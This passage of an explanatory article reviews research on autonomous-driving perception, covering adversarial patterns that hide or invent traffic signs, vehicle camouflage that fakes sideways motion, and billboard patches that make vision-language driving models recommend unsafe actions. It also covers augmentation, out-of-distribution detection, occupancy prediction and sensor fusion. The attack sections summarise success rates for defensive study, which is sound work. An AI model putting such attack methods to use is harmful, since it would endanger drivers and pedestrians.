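If the system has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and shows the driver any sign it detects at least once, a pattern that makes the network miss a real sign 90 per cent of the time will keep it hidden throughout with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. A pattern that makes the network detect a false sign only 10 per cent of the time will make that sign appear with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. A pattern therefore has to fool the network much more often to hide a sign from the driver than to invent one.

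Independence is a strong assumption, since errors in successive frames tend to cluster. If all ten moments had the same outcome, the chances would be 90 per cent for hiding and 10 per cent for inventing. A real approach probably falls between these two cases.

Wang and colleagues let the miss rate in these formulas vary with distance and applied them to printed signs they had measured outdoors with research detectors. Three hiding patterns that worked in 57, 87 and 48 per cent of frames had calculated success rates of only 7, 45 and 5 per cent for a whole approach. One earlier team had designed both a hiding pattern and an inventing pattern. The inventing pattern worked in about a third as many frames as the hiding pattern, but its calculated success rate was almost twice as high, at 88 per cent.

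These figures are calculated, not measured on cars, and they depend heavily on how long a system must see a sign before storing it. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows this time, so the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in a little over two seconds, or about 45 intervals of 0.05 seconds. If a pattern has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each interval, it would stop the system from storing the sign on about 1 per cent of approaches with 0.05-second intervals and 79 per cent with one-second intervals.

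*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a road test in which two production cars with sign readers drove past invented signs on a sunny afternoon. The cars' displays showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97 per cent of the drives. The researchers moved the car away after each run to clear its memory. The result fits the any-moment formula but doesn't confirm it, because an invented sign that fooled the network in nearly every frame would have succeeded as often in a system without a memory.

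The formulas also apply to ordinary changes in appearance. A system with this kind of memory needs to recognise a faded stop sign only once during the approach. If a shop sign resembles a speed limit from one angle, the mistaken limit could stay on the display after the resemblance has gone. When a system reads one real speed-limit sign as another, the result depends on the closest view if later readings replace the stored one, and on the first, most distant view if they don't.

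Storing an object's position for a minute makes sense only if the object stays still. A pedestrian who was at the kerb a minute ago could be somewhere else by now, so a system has to rely on recent frames to avoid people and vehicles.

### When a fixed pattern looks like movement

Tracking can also turn small errors into a larger one. If a detector places a parked car half a metre too far to the left in every frame, the tracker records a stationary car in slightly the wrong place. But if the error grows from frame to frame, the tracker calculates a sideways speed for the car, and the prediction stage may forecast that it will pull out.

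*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a fixed pattern on a vehicle's body can have this effect. The camera car sees the pattern from a changing angle as it approaches, so the error in the vehicle's estimated position changes too. Averaged over three detectors and two groups of scenes, the error was 12 centimetres in the first frame, 29 in the second and 52 in the third. If those frames were half a second apart, the vehicle would seem to drift sideways at 0.4 metres per second.

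The researchers passed these positions to two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. The planners commanded hard braking, defined as at least 3 metres per second squared, in 55 and 62 per cent of scenes that the researchers had not used to design the pattern. The paper's highest figure, 87.5 per cent, comes from eight scenes that the researchers had used both to design and to test the pattern.

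The team drew the camouflage onto recorded images from nuScenes, a collection of driving data, rather than testing it on a road. They chose scenes in which the vehicle was close to the car's path and the viewing angle changed enough. The pattern had little effect on detectors other than the one it was made for, with a final error of at most 13 centimetres. An ordinary paint scheme might occasionally cause a growing error by accident, but the study offers no evidence of how often.

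A smoothing rule that rejects sudden jumps would not remove this error, because the false movement is gradual and physically plausible. A radar or lidar measurement of the vehicle's real position could reveal the error if the software gave that measurement enough weight.

### End-to-end planners in simulation

An end-to-end system may have no separate tracker with rules that an engineer can inspect. If the network receives earlier frames, training determines how much it relies on them. Relying on earlier frames could help or hurt, and all the available tests were run in simulation.

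Some of the tests are open-loop: researchers score a planned path, but the plan doesn't change what the camera sees next. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, so the next image depends on where it has gone. The car may get a better view as it moves closer and correct itself, or its first mistake may put it in a position where another is more likely. *AD²* (2026) warns of such cascading errors and notes that researchers have done very little closed-loop testing of end-to-end systems with adversarial patterns.

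*Off the Rails* (2026) gives results for two end-to-end planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. With a fixed adversarial pattern, DiffusionDrive came dangerously close in time to a collision in 22.8 per cent of cases, up from 4.9 per cent. The pattern had little effect on GTRS-Dense, but the researchers don't take this as proof of robustness, because changes made directly to the digital image badly degraded its performance.

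### Vision-language drivers in simulation

Fernandez and colleagues used a simulator to test three camera-only systems that describe the scene in words and recommend an action. The researchers put adversarial patterns on a bus-shelter advertisement near a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard near a concrete barrier. With the patterns in view, the systems recommended the unsafe action, accelerating or turning towards the barrier, in 73.5 to 76 per cent of sampled frames. Without the patterns, the systems gave inappropriate advice in 4 to 6 per cent.

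The errors came in long runs. The researchers sampled a frame every half second, and the longest run of unsafe advice in a trial averaged 6.2 to 7.8 samples, or roughly 3 to 4 seconds. A vote over three or five samples would not have corrected these errors. At 30 km/h, the speed in the crossing scene, a car travels about 25 metres in 3 seconds. The patterns lost their effect at distances under 5 metres, but a car braking hard from that speed needs nearly 6 metres to stop, so the correct advice would come too late.

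The systems also sometimes gave unsafe advice while describing the danger. On the motorway, OmniDrive mentioned the barrier in 58.3 per cent of frames and recommended turning towards it in 75.6 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so it did both in at least a third of the frames. However, the researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords like "barrier", which would also match a sentence saying there was no barrier, so the true share could be lower.

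The researchers call their experiments closed-loop, but their success rate is based on recommendations in sampled frames. It shows that the advice was wrong for long enough to matter, but not how often a car that followed it would have hit the pedestrian or the barrier.

Using a different model gave little protection in a companion study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025). Patterns designed for one of the three systems kept 73 to 91 per cent of their effect on the others. This contrasts with the results for the production cars on the car-park roof and for the camouflage of Ju and colleagues. One reason may be that two of the three systems use closely related vision encoders, the part of the network that turns an image into feature vectors. The study attributes 77 to 82 per cent of the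 systems' weakness to the encoder, so most of it seems to arise before the language model starts reasoning. Combining the predictions of several systems reduced the attacks' success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but it stayed at about 60 per cent.

A model can also fail to brake when nothing looks unusual. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines a driving model that reasons about the scene before it acts. An open-loop test compared simulated scenes that were identical except for one obstacle. The model's planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1 per cent of scenes at familiar sites and 65.0 per cent at new ones.

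The researchers then ran a closed-loop test in 24 scenes reconstructed from real drives, in which the model could replan repeatedly as it approached. Adding a stationary vehicle raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes that the model had driven without a collision, 13 ended in one after the vehicle was added. The inserted vehicle may have looked slightly artificial, and a model that crashes in a quarter of unaltered scenes is far from a finished product. But a closer view usually did not prevent a collision, and the researchers attribute the failure to a weak link between perceiving a hazard and acting on it, which better recognition alone would not fix.

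## What makes recognition depend less on appearance?

Engineers can try to keep a network's features stable when an object's appearance changes. They can also accept that the features will change and give the car a warning or a measurement that depends less on recognising the object.

### Training on more looks

A network trained on photographs of snow-covered stop signs is more likely to recognise others. These photographs are scarce and take time to label, so engineers often alter pictures they already have. If software makes a sunny street look rainy without moving anything, the existing bounding boxes and labels are still correct.

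The invented stop-sign example shows how such training helps and how it can backfire. If training on the faded, partly covered sign adds its feature values twice to the stop-sign weights and subtracts them once from the speed-limit weights, the stop-sign weights change from (4, 3, 2) to (4.8, 3.4, 3.6) and the speed-limit weights from (−2, −1, 5) to (−2.4, −1.2, 4.2).

| Sign | Features | Scores before (stop, speed limit) | Scores after (stop, speed limit) |
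|---|---|---|---|
| Faded stop sign | (0.4, 0.2, 0.8) | 3.80, 3.00 | 5.48, 2.16 |
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | (0.1, 0, 1.0) | 2.40, 4.80 | 4.08, 3.96 |

The network now scores the faded sign as a stop sign by a wide margin, but it also labels the ordinary speed-limit sign a stop sign. Lettering was the faded sign's strongest feature, so the training made lettering count as evidence for a stop sign. Including enough speed-limit signs in the same training would reduce the weight given to that evidence.

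In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) tested a detector that finds trackside cones for a university racing car. They simulated fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness and darkness, raised the strength of each in small steps and recorded when the detector first failed. Across 100 photographs and all seven conditions, the original detector failed at an average of 83.9 per cent of full strength. After training on simulated bad weather and light, it failed at an average of 89.6 per cent.

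The gain was uneven. The figure for sun flare rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent, but the figure for snow fell from 72.4 per cent to 69.7 or lower in every retrained version. Two later versions were trained further, one of them on real photographs of bad conditions, and both did slightly worse overall than the first retrained version. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that the network was losing some of what it had learned earlier.

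The evidence for forgetting is weak because the differences are small and the simulated snow had an odd effect. In a separate test of four general-purpose detectors, confidence dropped sharply at the weakest snow setting, then recovered as the snow got heavier. A test that stops at the first failure measures such an effect poorly. The first round of retraining also added pictures of orange cones, so the simulated weather may not account for all of the gain.

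More realistic alterations seem to work better. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes a comparison on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. Style transfer, which repaints one picture in the look of another, led to better detection in actual bad conditions than hand-written weather formulas. *FrozenDrive* (2026) produces night and rain pictures from a written prompt. A driving network trained on them detected objects and planned paths better at night than networks trained on pictures from hand-made filters or two rival image generators.

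The repainted picture must still match its labels. If a generator makes a pedestrian fade into the darkness, the training data will contain a box labelled "pedestrian" with no visible pedestrian inside. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) therefore prioritises preserving pedestrians' shapes over making the night look realistic. Training on its pictures improved two pedestrian detectors, though the paper does not claim that the gains would extend to other cameras or places.

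Training images cannot cover every way an object might look. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes full coverage of road conditions as very hard to achieve and warns that synthetic data can worsen performance on real roads. Training AlexNet on odd poses, as described earlier, helped it much less with objects it had not seen in those poses.

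### Keeping general-purpose features fixed

Another approach is to take features from a network already trained on a huge, general collection of images and keep that network frozen, meaning it is not trained any further. Only the later layers, which turn the features into a driving path, learn from driving data.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, tested this idea with DINOv3, a network trained on unlabelled images. They first needed a test in which only appearance changed. Real footage rarely provides one, because rainy and sunny drives usually take place on different roads with different traffic.

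They took 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives, and used an image generator to repaint each in ten styles: heavy rain, heavy snow, dawn, dusk, light dust, dappled light, motion blur, digital noise, a faded old photograph and a toy-like video game. The road layout, the other vehicles and the human driver's recorded path stayed the same, so a worse plan in a repainted scene should be due to the new look, assuming the generator moved nothing important. The researchers call the change in geometry negligible but report no measurement of it.

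The tests covered three end-to-end planners, each using three forward-facing cameras. LTF calculates a path directly, DiffusionDrive starts from rough paths and refines them, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of ready-made paths and picks the best. Each planner had an original version, one with extra training on five of the ten styles, and one with frozen DINOv3 features. All the tests used the other five styles, in scenes left out of the extra training.

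The score, out of 100, combines progress, lane keeping, comfort and time to collision. It then applies penalties for causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction or running a red light.

| Planner | Version | Original look | New looks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | Original | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% |
| LTF | Five extra styles | 85.2 | 81.9 | 3.8% |
| LTF | Frozen DINOv3 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 1.0% |
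| DiffusionDrive | Original | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% |
| DiffusionDrive | Five extra styles | 86.6 | 82.0 | 5.3% |
| DiffusionDrive | Frozen DINOv3 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | Original | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | Five extra styles | 87.9 | 85.2 | 3.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | Frozen DINOv3 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 0.7% |

Extra styles removed between a third and three fifths of the loss, and frozen features removed roughly nine tenths. The original planners' average losses were 6 to 10 per cent, too small to call a catastrophic collapse, as Wang and colleagues do, although some individual plans were dangerous. In one snowy scene, LTF's path left the road and hit the kerb. GTRS-Dense mostly became too cautious. Its progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, while its collision score fell only from 99.0 to 97.7. In one repainted scene, it planned hardly any movement.

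With a smaller version of DINOv3, LTF lost 2.2 per cent when the features stayed frozen and 7.5 per cent when training could adjust them, although both versions scored 86.4 on the original scenes. Starting with good features was not enough, evidently because training on ordinary drives altered them to suit the look of those drives. Tesla's training also adjusts the first layers of its network, according to Elluswamy, but it uses far more varied footage, so FSD would not necessarily lose as much.

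Part of the improvement may come from size, since the main version of DINOv3 is much larger than the image networks in the original LTF and DiffusionDrive. The study doesn't report whether this version would run fast enough in a car. The planners' own training didn't include the five test styles, but DINOv3's general training images probably included plenty of rain, snow and old photographs.

Frozen features helped less on a harder set of real and computer-generated scenes. They raised LTF's score from 25.2 to 30.4, barely more than the 30.2 it reached with the five extra styles, and GTRS-Dense's from 45.4 to 46.7. The researchers repainted whole scenes and did not test one strangely painted lorry among ordinary traffic or a lorry on its side. The car also never followed the planned paths, so nobody knows whether the small remaining errors would build up over a drive.

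### Noticing what is unfamiliar

A system could also detect when an object resembles none of the classes it has learned, and then slow down or prompt the driver to take over. A classifier's probabilities are a poor guide to whether an object is unfamiliar, because they always add up to one. Cosine similarities to class prototypes don't have this constraint, so they can all be low at once.

In the invented example, the two weight vectors can serve as the class prototypes. A plain octagonal lid lying by the road would have a strong outline but no red or lettering, so its features would be (2, 0, 0).

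| Object | Classifier's label | Probability | Cosine similarity to that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | Stop sign | 0.9995 | 0.98 |
| Faded and partly covered | Stop sign | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Slightly worse | Speed-limit sign | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Octagonal lid | Stop sign | Over 0.9999 | 0.74 |

The classifier's confidence is higher for the lid than for the clean sign. If the system warns whenever the similarity is below 0.75, it catches both the lid and the mislabelled sign. With a threshold of 0.9, it would also give a false warning about the faded sign, which is labelled correctly. With a threshold of 0.65, it would miss both the lid and the mislabelled sign.

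In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on ten nuScenes classes that did not include horse-drawn carriages. When they showed it a Fiaker, a horse-drawn carriage that carries tourists around Vienna, it labelled the carriage a car with high certainty, even though its training had included artificial borderline pictures meant to make it less certain. The researchers had also averaged the network's score vectors for each class. The carriage's vector had a low cosine similarity to the average for cars, so this method correctly marked the carriage as unfamiliar.

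The advantage was less clear across many pictures. When the researchers mixed nuScenes objects with general photographs, the best similarity threshold sorted familiar from unfamiliar with 87.1 per cent accuracy, and the best probability threshold with 87.4 per cent. With KITTI objects, similarity was more accurate, at 89.6 per cent compared with 84.6 per cent. The researchers chose each threshold already knowing which objects were familiar, which an engineer can't do for objects the car hasn't yet encountered.

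Even an accurate warning system produces many false alarms when unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose one object in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a system catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary objects. Among a million objects, it gives 95 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones. A car that braked at every warning would be unusable, but a stricter threshold would miss more unfamiliar objects.

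Researchers often compare methods by setting each one to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar pixels, then counting the ordinary pixels it flags by mistake. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this on road pictures with animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. Wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the ordinary pixels in a 1920 by 1080 frame would produce about 100,000 false warnings.

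A detector also can't warn about an object unless it has drawn a box around it. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found that unknown objects resembling known ones are easier to locate than those that look very different, but are more often mistaken for known objects. The usual tests obscure cases where a detector misses an unknown object entirely, so a method can look better in testing than it would on a road.

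Vassilev and colleagues instead use disagreement between detectors as a warning. They run five detectors on the same image and measure how much the detectors' confidence in a stop sign varies. A wide spread suggests an unreliable answer. But all five detectors were trained on MS-COCO, so they may fail on the same images. If all five miss the sign, the spread is zero, just as it would be if all five detected it with equal confidence. The average confidence would show that no detector had found a sign, but it wouldn't show whether the image contained one.

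Networks that process lidar data need such warnings too. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a method that picks out armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats on the road without also flagging ordinary tree trunks in forests, as two earlier methods did.

*ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the prototype idea to a camera-based system that divides the space around a car into small cubes and labels each one. The method compares a cube's features with the average for its predicted class, both over all of training and within the current scene. It also compares the cube's class scores with the scene's average for that class. The largest mismatch becomes the warning score.

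The test sets come from *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025), which inserted 26 kinds of artificial object into recorded street scenes and added a set with real unfamiliar objects. On one artificial set, the new method scored 27.9 out of 100 for finding the objects with few false warnings, compared with 10.8 for the earlier method. On the real objects, the new method scored 8.0 and the earlier one 3.1.

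Those are large relative gains from a very low start. Another measure is the chance that an unfamiliar cube gets a higher warning score than a familiar one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The method scored 64 per cent on one artificial set, only 47 per cent on the other, and 62 per cent on the real objects.

### Predicting filled space without a name

A driving system can avoid a wardrobe without identifying it as a wardrobe. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into cubes and predicts which ones are filled, and the planner only has to keep the car out of those. If the cubes have sides of 20 centimetres, a wardrobe one metre wide, 60 centimetres deep and two metres tall fills 150 of them.

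Many systems, however, make this prediction as part of naming the object. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, "empty" is one of the labels, alongside "road", "car" and the rest. The space an unfamiliar object fills is therefore marked as occupied only if some other label scores higher than "empty", much as a detector reports an object only if some label scores higher than "background". *LOC* (2025) notes that camera-based occupancy systems typically train on a fixed list of classes and cannot handle unknown ones.

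Zhang and colleagues give the example of a piece of clothing in a street scene. SGN, an existing camera-based system, marked only a few scattered cubes as filled, which a planner might treat as noise. With the researchers' additions, SGN recovered the clothing's shape.

That is one chosen picture, and the overall figures are less impressive. They measure the overlap between predicted and true filled space in scenes with inserted objects. The additions raised SGN's overlap from 39.1 to 40.3 per cent, but lowered it from 41.6 to 40.9 per cent for another system, VoxDet. If a system predicts the right number of filled cubes, an overlap of 40 per cent means about 57 per cent of them are in the right place. The overlap figures cover whole scenes, which are mostly road, buildings and plants. The paper doesn't separately report how much of each unfamiliar object the systems marked as filled, and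 a planner would need that information.

The improvement also relies partly on known classes. The method fills in features for areas the camera cannot see by blending the average features of the best-fitting classes. This makes sense for the hidden half of a parked car, but an object of an unknown class has no average of its own.

Camera-based occupancy prediction therefore relies largely on learned appearance. Lidar usually supplies the true shape of each scene during training, but in use the network has only images and must infer which space is occupied from what occupied space looked like in training. Such inferences can fail, as with the depth network that missed a fridge until it had a painted shadow. Stereo and motion can add geometric evidence if the network learns to use it.

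Some designs rely less on training. *DSOcc* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rule based on depth to calculate how likely a cube is to be filled, and combines several frames to decide what fills it. An error in the depth would still put the object in the wrong cubes. Most systems also rely on labelled scenes from the same setting and exact knowledge of the cameras' positions. *OccAny* (2026) instead predicts occupancy in unfamiliar cities from uncalibrated cameras, and it beat general-purpose geometry networks on two sets of urban driving data. However, an unfamiliar street full of ordinary cars is an easier test than an unfamiliar object.

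The detector in *Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) learns to label objects as harmful or harmless instead of naming them. It uses a camera and lidar in a simulator, and an object counts as harmful if it lies in a zone ahead of the car. The zone's length in metres is twice the car's speed in metres per second, plus a fixed safety distance. At 108 km/h, the zone is 60 metres plus the fixed distance, but a car braking hard from that speed needs 75 metres to stop, so a real car would need a zone whose length grows faster with speed.

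### Adding radar or lidar

To find out how much radar or lidar would help a camera-only system with unfamiliar objects, researchers would have to train versions with and without the extra sensor on the same scenes, then change how the objects look and compare the results. The best recent comparison covers bad weather instead of unfamiliar objects, and includes no camera-only system.

In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) compared combinations of sensors on K-Radar, a set of drives recorded in seven kinds of weather. They measured how well each system located saloon cars on a map seen from above, using average precision out of 100. CRN, a camera and radar system, scored 41.5 over all weather, and 66.4 with lidar added. Adding lidar to a second camera and radar system raised its score from 46.7 to 64.9. Lidar evidently supplied position information that the camera and radar together did not.

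Adding a camera to lidar and radar was less reliable. The table groups the drives by how clear the camera's view was, and shows two systems before and after the researchers added a camera and retrained everything. The last column shows results for their own method of combining the sensors.

| System | Camera view | Lidar and radar | Camera added | Camera added with RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | Clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
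| L4DR | Partly blocked | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| L4DR | Fully blocked | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF | Clear | 68.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| 3D-LRF | Partly blocked | 73.0 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| 3D-LRF | Fully blocked | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

When snow, rain or fog blocked the camera's whole view, both systems performed worse with the camera than without it. A combined system can therefore still perform worse when the image changes, because it has learned to rely on features that are no longer there. The comparison within each row is fair, but the rows contain different roads and traffic, so the drop from clear to blocked views doesn't measure the effect of weather alone. Lidar and radar may also have worked less well in the worst conditions.

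RAF reduces the harm by estimating how reliable each part of the image is. People first label whole images as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked. During training, the network learns to make camera features agree with the lidar and radar features at the same spot in clear images and disagree in fully blocked ones. The degree of agreement is then used to train a small extra network to estimate reliability from the camera image alone. Features from a completely unreliable region keep only a fifth of their strength. With a camera but no reliability map, L4DR's best overall score was 78.6. Adding a map lowered the score to 76.4 without this training and raised it to 80.2 with it, so the network needed the training, not just the map, to discount a bad camera.

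Supporters of camera-only systems usually cite cost first. Fang and colleagues call camera-based occupancy prediction efficient and cost-effective, and Wang and colleagues also cite the ease of fitting cameras to large numbers of vehicles. Neither study gives prices. The argument that cameras need less computation is weaker, at least for these designs. 3D-LRF needed about 55 billion operations per frame with lidar and radar, and 397 billion with a camera and RAF added.

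A camera-only system is also easier to keep aligned. When lidar is added, a small error in the recorded position of one sensor puts a lidar point on the wrong pixel. Park and colleagues had to search a small area around each expected pixel for the best match, which raised L4DR's score from 80.2 to 82.0.

Musk used the argument about conflicting sensors when he said that radar was adding more noise than signal. The K-Radar results support the general point that an extra sensor can make a system worse, although there the harmful sensor was the camera. They also show that combining the sensors better can remove most of the harm, which weakens the case for leaving one out.

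After training, RAF's reliability map needs only the camera image. A car maker could in principle train one with data from test cars that have lidar and radar, then use it in camera-only cars to detect a blocked view, which Tesla's software failed to do in the crashes NHTSA reviewed. Park and colleagues did not test this use, and the map would still provide no information about a strange object in plain view.
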